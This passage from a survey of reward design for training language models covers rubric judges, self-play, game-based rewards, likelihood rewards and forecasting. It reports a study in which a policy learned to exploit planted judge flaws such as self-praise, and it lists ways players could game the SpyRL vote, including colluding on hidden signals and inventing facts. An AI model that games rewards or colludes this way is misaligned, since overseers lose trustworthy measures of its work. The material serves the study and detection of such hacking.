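A judge can agree with a reference on ordinary answers and still have a flaw that a model will find during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such flaws by adding 0.5 to a judge's normal rubric score whenever the answer had a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B against each flawed judge on medical questions and instruction-following tasks.

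The policy learned to exploit the flaw in six of the eight runs. In the medical run that rewarded self-praise, the policy's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without the flaw raised it to 47.4. An agreement test could easily miss this flaw, because the bonus changes no scores until answers start to include self-praise.

The policy exploited some flaws much sooner than others. In the medical runs, it was exploiting blessing phrases by step 68 but self-praise only by step 460. Early in training, blessing phrases were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, but self-praise was more common in bad ones, so rewarding good answers discouraged it at first. The policy was slow to exploit the fixed format even after discovering it, probably because the format was hard to produce. When asked directly for the format, the policy produced it only 66% of the time, compared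 with at least 95% for the other features.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking by comparing answers from early and late in training. It detected all six cases, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases.

A judge can also become more useful without becoming more accurate. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that marked each criterion true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. The ratings produced a better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, they did so in seven of eight, even though they made that judge less accurate.

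The likely reason is that ratings produce fewer ties. If six of eight answers get the same reward, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and the policy can't learn which answer in those pairs is better. *RuACT* (2026) found that in about 61% of cases, the attempts either all met a criterion or all failed it, so the policy had nothing to learn from that criterion. Where they all met it, a more detailed judge could still find differences in quality 71% of the time.

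In 12 of the 16 settings, policies did best when the judge gave its mark before explaining it. The advantage was clearest with a weak judge, perhaps because explaining first let a wrong explanation bias the mark. Marking all the criteria in one call saved money but gave the better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons. These experiments used policies with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and many of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs, so the evidence for any one setting is weak.

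### Who writes the rubric?

Experts wrote the rubrics for HealthBench and PRBench, but a training set may need thousands, so developers often have a strong model write them. The medical rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and in Mahmoud and colleagues' study came from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection, so some of the gaps may occur only in model-written rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair such defects before training starts.

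A model can also write the rubrics for its own training. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extended self-play to open-ended tasks by giving one model three roles. The proposer reads a Wikipedia document and writes a task, which might call for a long answer, a summary or a plan. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same document, writes a rubric and later marks the answers. The solver sees only the task and has to search for the information it needs.

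The solver's reward is its rubric score plus small bonuses for correct format and for searching. The proposer's reward has the same form as in R-Zero, but uses the solver's average rubric score instead of its success rate. The table shows average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks. It includes a version trained on about 9,000 existing prompts.

| Model | Before training | Existing prompts | SCOPE |
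|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

SCOPE therefore did about as well as the existing prompts, without requiring collected prompts or a stronger judge. Some of the gain came from learning to use the search tool, but Qwen3-8B gained 3.4 of its 5.4 points after the first round, when it could already use the tool.

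When either of two safeguards was removed, the trained Qwen3-8B scored lower on average than the untrained model. One safeguard reduced the reward for answers longer than 1,024 tokens. Without it, the solver wrote longer and longer answers and cut its reasoning to make room for them, and the average fell to 32.8. The other rejected tasks that had little to do with the document. Without it, the proposer drifted towards generic tasks and the average fell to 37.4.

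Kwan and colleagues then varied the size of the model that wrote the rubrics and of the model that marked the answers. Varying the marker from 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the average by only 0.7 points. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter rubric writer with a 4-billion-parameter one lowered the average by 2.8 points. This was because the smaller model often left out specific facts from the document, so almost any answer on the topic could pass. A developer with a limited budget should probably spend more on writing the rubric than on marking with it.

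Qwen3-8B worked as its own judge in SCOPE but failed in Plesner and colleagues' study. SCOPE penalised long answers, trained the solver for only 60 steps and built its rubrics around facts in a document. Any of these might explain the difference, but no experiment has yet tested them separately.

### Keeping different failures apart

A single total can hide why an answer failed. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, addressed this by training a large model, Ling-3.0-Flash, to write small web applications. Their reward has stages:

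| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong output format or invalid code | 0 |
| Valid code that fails when it runs | 0.1 |
| Working application | 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − penalty for unmet criteria) |

A working application with a penalty of 0.25 earns 0.8. A working application that fails almost every criterion still earns more than one that crashes, so the policy can learn to make an application run before it can make a good one.

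The judge also identifies the code that probably caused each failure. If an attempt scores below its group's average, training penalizes that code three times as heavily as the rest. If it scores above average, training reinforces the apparently sound code slightly more than the faulty code. The table shows the share of applications that passed on MiniAppBench, a benchmark of such tasks.

| Training | Pass rate |
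|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 26.85% |
| Reward of 1 only if every criterion is met | 27.00% |
| Staged reward | 33.00% |
| Staged reward, always penalising faulty code | 37.00% |
| Staged reward, with the full weighting | 41.25% |

The all-or-nothing reward added almost nothing, probably because so few attempts met every criterion. ProRubric's groups are a compromise between this and the ordinary sum, since they give credit for each part of the task that is fully completed, even if other parts are not. Jin and colleagues did not test an ordinary weighted sum, so the six-point gain from the staged reward may come mostly from partial credit rather than from separating crashes from unmet criteria.

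The evidence for locating faults is stronger, because the last three rows share the same staged reward. Always penalising faulty code did worse than the full weighting, perhaps because it discouraged parts of attempts that were better than the alternatives. The method depends on a judge that can trace a failure to particular lines. This is easier in a program than in an essay, where the problem may be something the writer left out. The judge also inferred each application's behaviour from its code, so it may be vulnerable to the padding that the Qwen Team saw in its web-page experiments.

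## Can an open-ended task be turned into a game with a checkable outcome?

A rubric still needs a judge to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. Some designers try to avoid scoring quality by hiding a fact, having the policy do the real task, and checking whether another player can recover the fact from the result.

Suppose the real task is to summarise a report. A program picks one of two similar reports at random, records its choice and gives that report to the policy. A second model then receives the policy's summary and both reports, and predicts which one was summarised. The program can check this prediction exactly, even though it can't judge whether a summary is good. Vague summaries tend to lose because they fit both reports. But a summary that gives only the report's reference number would win every time.

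*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach *task transformation*. In its version, a program records a hidden value, such as which passage it removed from a text. The policy does the task, the players answer a question about the hidden value using only the finished work, and the program compares their answers with its record. The designer still has to choose a question that good work makes easier to answer, and no program can check that choice.

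### One round with four players

The main example, SpyRL, is based on the party game *Who Is the Spy?* Several copies of a model do the same task, but one of them, the spy, gets a damaged version of the text. All the players then read one another's work and vote on who the spy is. The experiments used five players, but a round with four is easier to follow.

Suppose the text is a report on a town's leaking water pipes. Players A, B and C get the whole report. Player D is the spy, and its copy lacks the passage on repair costs. All four write summaries. D's summary is vague about the cost, and B's mistakenly leaves it out. In the vote, A, B and C name D as the spy, while D names B.

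The voters' reward is 1 for naming the spy and 0 otherwise, so A, B and C earn 1 and D earns 0. The writers' reward depends on the votes each player receives. Let m be a player's votes, m_spy the spy's votes, m̄ the average for the players with full copies, and n the number of those players:

spy's reward = −β × (m_spy − m̄)

other writers' reward = (β / n) × (m_spy − m̄) − λ × (m − m̄)

The constant β sets how much reward is at stake between the spy and the other players, and λ sets the penalty for a player with a full copy who attracts more votes than the others with full copies. The rewards always add up to zero. As in *SPIRAL*, training subtracts each role's running average from its rewards, because the spy has the harder job. In the table, β and λ are both 1, and the running averages are hypothetical values of −2 for spies and +0.67 for other players.

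| Player | Votes received | Writing reward | Push after subtracting the role's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1.22 | +0.56 |
| B | 1 | +0.22 | −0.44 |
| C | 0 | +1.22 | +0.56 |
| D (spy) | 3 | −2.67 | −0.67 |

B was on the winning side, but training still discourages its summary because it did worse than players with full copies usually do.

Training alternates between voting and writing. It improves the voters until they find the spy about 90% of the time, then the writers until the voters are wrong at least 40% of the time. Training both at once lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's average on five maths tests from 42.4 to 35.3, whereas alternating raised it to 50.8. Wang and colleagues think untrained voters gave the writers misleading rewards.

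### Who preferred the results, and to what?

After this training, Qwen3-8B had a win rate of 75.4% on summaries and 77.3% on creative writing against the same model before training, with GPT-4o as the judge. The first figure is an average over five sets of texts, and the second matches the average over two writing benchmarks. An untrained model scored about 52% against itself, so the gains are large, but neither figure is a comparison with a human writer.

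Other evidence supports this result. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the averages were 76.1% and 77.4%. Ten PhD students ranked responses to 400 writing prompts without knowing which model wrote each one. They preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model to the untrained one on 80.0% of the prompts from one benchmark and 85.0% from the other. The 8-billion-parameter model's summaries of government reports also improved on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference summaries by counting matching words in the same order, from 29.0 to 34.1.

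SpyRL also did about as well as rubric training with GPT-4o as the judge, winning 48.9% and 48.2% of comparisons on the two writing benchmarks. The rubric run cost about $900 in judging fees, which SpyRL avoids. However, the rubric run lasted 50 iterations, while SpyRL's main runs lasted 100, some of which were spent on voting.

The choice of task mattered. A model trained on the summary version won 59.1% of creative-writing comparisons with the untrained model, but one trained on a maths version won only 40.9%. Yin and colleagues had found that maths training improved open-ended answers, but they started from a base model, which could improve just by learning to answer properly.

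### How to avoid votes without writing better

The program can check votes against the spy's identity, but it can't check the quality of the writing, so a writer's reward still depends on other models' judgments. A comment in Wang and colleagues' algorithm labels the voters' rewards verifiable and the writers' rewards "non-verifiable". Checking votes against the spy's identity gives voters an incentive to improve that ordinary model judges lack, but it tests only whether they can find the spy.

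The voters' instructions also contain something close to a rubric. In the creative-writing game, voters are told to look for stories that are off-theme, shallow, badly constructed, unoriginal or out of step with the others. Some of the improvement may come from those criteria. In the maths version, the model scored 79.5% on MATH-500 with the full game and 71.6% with the spy removed, so the spy helped there. Wang and colleagues don't report the same test for writing.

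To check whether votes track quality, GPT-4o ranked the players in 100 games of each kind, and those who received more votes tended to rank lower. But the rankings included the spy, whose damaged copy should make its work both worse and more suspicious, so the spy could account for some of the correlation. A correlation among only the players with full copies would be better evidence, since a good summary has to beat other summaries of the same text.

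A writer could avoid votes in several ways that don't make its work better:

- It could write what the others are likely to write. An unusual reading of the text, however good, looks suspicious.
- It could quote a small detail from every paragraph to prove that it saw them all, which makes a poor summary.
- The players could settle on a signal, such as ending with the last noun in the source. Voters would learn to look for the signal because it helps them find the spy, so the checkable half of the game would strengthen the trick.
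- The spy could invent a plausible version of the missing passage. Voters with the full text may catch a contradiction, but a successful bluff pays, and the same policy also writes as an ordinary player.

Wang and colleagues don't report looking for these behaviours. Neither ROUGE-L nor an overall preference counts invented facts directly, so a developer should check for those separately. The vote measures whether a piece of writing shows knowledge of the whole source, but it doesn't always show whether the writer chose the important points, and it may penalise originality.

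In a related game, a critic tries to pick which of two answers an expert wrote, and a policy tries to write answers that the critic mistakes for the expert's. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov train both in *Escaping the Verifier* (2025). The policy's win rate against expert poems was 19.1 points higher than that of other methods that need no checker. The game rewards resemblance to expert work, so a poem that is better than the expert's but recognisably different can lose.

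### Rewarding reasoning that makes a known answer likely

If the designer already has a good answer, there is a way to use it without a judge. VeriFree, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, has the policy write its reasoning but not its answer. The software adds the stored answer and calculates how likely the policy was to write it at that point:

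reward = π(y* | x, z)

Here x is the question, z is the reasoning and y* is the stored answer. Suppose the answer is 6, and after a given piece of reasoning the policy would write 6 on 70% of tries. An exact answer matcher would reward 70% of tries with 1 and the rest with 0, while VeriFree gives 0.7 every time. The average reward is the same, but VeriFree removes the randomness of sampling the final answer. It also gives different rewards to reasoning that leads to the right answer 1% of the time and reasoning that does so 5% of the time, while a matcher would usually give both 0.

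The update also makes the stored answer more likely, in proportion to the reward. This weighting matters when the reasoning is bad. If the stored answer is 6 but the policy's reasoning ends with "a total of 7 apples", some earlier methods would still train it to write 6 next. VeriFree hardly does so, because 6 is unlikely after that reasoning and the reward is therefore small.

On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, VeriFree raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 59.8% to 67.2%, while training with a small model as the matcher raised it to 65.9%. For two smaller Qwen models, the methods scored within half a point of each other. VeriFree's main advantage is therefore that it needs no second model as a matcher, so the model being trained can't learn to exploit the matcher's mistakes.

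VeriFree's reward depends on whether the reasoning leads to the stored answer, not on whether the reasoning is valid. The invented Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium, under which the number of trucks must be 20, would make 20 very likely and earn nearly the full reward. VeriFree also gives no credit for writing 1.6 if the stored answer is 8/5. Gupta and Joshi conclude that it replaces the false positives of a model-based matcher with the false negatives of exact matching. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to a set of maths problems, scores improved only slightly.

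### What happens when the answer is long?

Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long answer earns a reward close to zero even when each token is likely. If the policy gives each token of a 200-token answer a 90% chance, the whole answer has a chance of about 0.7 in a billion. Better reasoning that raised each token to 91% would raise this only to about 6 in a billion, which is still practically zero.

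*RLPR* (2025) uses the tokens' average probability instead, so the rewards in this example are 0.90 and 0.91. It reports scores 7.6 and 7.5 points above VeriFree's on two tests of maths and science. According to Gupta and Joshi, this reward ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one about 90% of the time on general questions, compared with 69% for a model-based matcher and 61% for a rule-based one. The reward still gives too little credit to correct paraphrases.

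Another option is to use the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum. The two answers in the example then score −21.1 and −18.9, a difference large enough to learn from. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that only this version worked well on both short maths answers and long answers, while VeriFree made no progress on the long ones. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which log-probability methods did worse than answer matchers, so the details of the update probably matter too.

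All these rewards also work less well on long answers. Most words in an essay are easy to predict from the words just before them, whatever reasoning came first, so the reference essay may get a high probability even if the reasoning helped little. A very different essay that is just as good also earns no credit.

### A chain of keywords

A designer can instead extract a list of checkable points from the reference and look for them in the policy's answer. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, had GPT-4o-mini identify the key points in each reference answer and choose short keywords for each. They call this ordered list a reward chain. For each key point, a program finds the keywords in the answer and in the reference, and computes:

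score = length of the longest keyword sequence they share in the same order / length of the longer keyword list

The content reward is the average over the key points. GPT-4o-mini also writes small Python programs that check style, such as length and formatting. The final reward is the average of content and style.

Suppose the reference is "A newborn with a fever should see a doctor immediately", and the keywords are "newborn", "doctor" and "immediately". The answer "See a doctor immediately, because fever is dangerous in a newborn" contains all three, but only two are in the reference's order, so it scores 2/3. The answer "A newborn with a fever does not need to see a doctor immediately" scores 1. Jiang and colleagues use three references per prompt and keep the best score for each key point, which makes order matter less, but the answer with "not" would still score 1.

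Repeating a keyword doesn't raise the reward, because it lengthens the answer's keyword list. The checks add only 0.71% to the computation of a run with random rewards. The table gives average scores on five open-ended benchmarks for two Qwen2.5 base models. The reinforcement learning runs all used 10,000 prompts.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 |
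| Overlap with the reference's wording (BLEU) | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Average token probability (RLPR) | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Imitating 10,000 references | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Imitating 100,000 references | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| Keywords and style checks | 31.1 | 39.8 |

The random rewards produced almost no gains, so the gains depended on the references' content. The keyword method beat the reward model by 2.3 to 2.5 points, but beat imitation of the larger set by only 0.6 and 1.3. The method's clearest benefit is that it needs a tenth as many prompts, though it uses three references for each. The outcome measures whether an answer mentions the right things in roughly the right form, but not whether what it says about them is true.

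### A fixed model's surprise as the score

In a *cross-entropy game*, the score comes from how surprising a fixed language model finds a text. Hongler and Emil (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*, define the surprise of a text s after another text t as:

xent(s | t) = −log P(s | t)

In one game, the player sees a story s and writes a hint t of up to ten tokens. The score measures how much the hint helps a fixed model predict the story. It is xent(s) − xent(s | t), where xent(s | t) is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the story after reading the hint, and xent(s) is the same quantity without the hint. If xent is 600 without a hint and 560 after "keeper rescues stranded whale", the hint scores 40.

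The score is exact and needs no reference summary, but the best hint may not be a good summary. Hongler and Emil point out that a player can do well by repeating rare words from the story. To prevent this, they forbid the story's words, which makes the game resemble the secret-word games described earlier. In a two-player version, an opponent first writes up to 20 tokens, and the player must avoid the opponent's words instead of the story's.

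The ban doesn't solve the deeper problem that surprise and importance can differ. Leaving "not" out of a summary may reverse its meaning, even though the word may add little to the model's surprise. A list of unusual names can add a lot of surprise even when the names are unimportant. A policy could also search for strange strings that happen to affect the fixed model. Hongler and Emil suggest excluding games whose best strategies depend on extremely small probabilities, such as a game that rewards the most surprising text, which encourages random words. They propose the games mainly to measure what models can do, and they report no training results.

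### Letting the next chapter decide

Gurung and Lapata (2025) used a similar score for fiction in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*. Their policy reads information about a novel and writes a detailed plan for the next chapter. A frozen copy of the original model then measures how much the plan helps it predict the chapter the author wrote.

The measure is *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. The improvement is:

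I = 100 × (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it)

A plan that lowers the perplexity from 20 to 19.7 improves it by 1.5% and earns a reward of 0.9. The reward is 0 for improvements below 0.05%, 0.5 from 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 from 1% to 2%, and 1 from 2% upwards. The low first threshold matters because plans from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model made the predictions slightly worse on average.

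Gurung and Lapata used 30 books published in 2024 or later, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. The frozen model wrote new chapters from the plans, and people who work in creative writing compared them. These readers preferred chapters based on the trained policy's plans to chapters written without a plan 76.5% of the time, and to chapters based on the untrained policy's plans 64.7% of the time. Each figure comes from only 20 judgements, so the second could easily be due to chance. The improvement score correlated at 0.33 with people's preferences, so it is a weak guide to any one chapter.

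The task also requires less foresight than its name suggests. The policy receives a short synopsis of the next chapter and an outline of the whole book, so it mostly has to fill in details. The reward tracks whether those details fit the author's story, so even a better plot twist counts as a mistake if the author didn't choose it. Vague plans are another concern. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which uses a contrastive form of the reward, distinguishes specific plans from remarks such as "the chapter is interesting".

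### Letting events decide

A forecast can be checked against what actually happens. The usual reward is based on the *Brier score*, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, so the reward is the negative of the score. If an event has a 70% chance, saying 70% gives an average score of 0.21, while saying 90% gives 0.25 and saying 100% gives 0.30. A forecaster does best on average by stating the true chance, and a reward with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

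Luck can still decide a single question. In this example, the event happens 70% of the time, and whenever it does, the overconfident forecast of 90% beats the accurate one by 0.08. When the event doesn't happen, the overconfident forecast loses by 0.32, so the accurate forecast comes out ahead over many questions.

Training can destroy this advantage. Suppose a group contains only these two forecasts, and the training method divides by the spread of rewards. The higher-scoring forecast then gets a push of +1 and the other gets −1, however small the gap between their scores. The overconfident forecast wins 70% of the time, so its average push is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training favours it. *AlphaBet* (2026) warns more generally that the update can remove a proper scoring rule's incentives. Not dividing by the spread avoids the problem in this example.

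This may be one reason why models trained on outcomes could drift towards forecasts near 0% or 100% after enough training, as *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports. Memorising the outcomes of repeated questions could also cause this drift. The paper reports that training on outcomes improved Brier scores by 5% to 10%, but suggests stopping it early.

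Waiting for events to happen would make training very slow, so designers mostly use past events from after the model's training data ended. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports that training on such outcomes improved both accuracy and calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) turned 250,000 news articles into about 50,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. Its reward combined accuracy with a version of the Brier score. Rewarding accuracy alone hurt calibration, and using only the Brier score discouraged exploration on hard questions, perhaps because a model can limit its losses by giving every answer a low probability.

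Questions about past events can leak their answers. A search tool may return an article published after the event, or a question written from an article that reported the outcome may reveal it in the wording. A policy could then learn to look for leaks, as coding agents learned to look for old bug fixes. The news study tested its models on questions from May to August 2025, after the date of its last training article. *AlphaBet* gives its agents dated evidence and filters out material that leaks the answer. Even with perfect filters, each new model's training data covers more past events, so designers have to keep finding newer questions.

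An outcome reward measures accuracy and calibration but not the quality of the reasoning behind a forecast. A forecaster who studies the polls and one who copies a betting market get the same reward if both say 70%. Advice is even harder to score, because its value depends on what would have happened otherwise. A company that follows its model's advice to open a shop in Leeds can see how that shop does, but not how one in York would have done.
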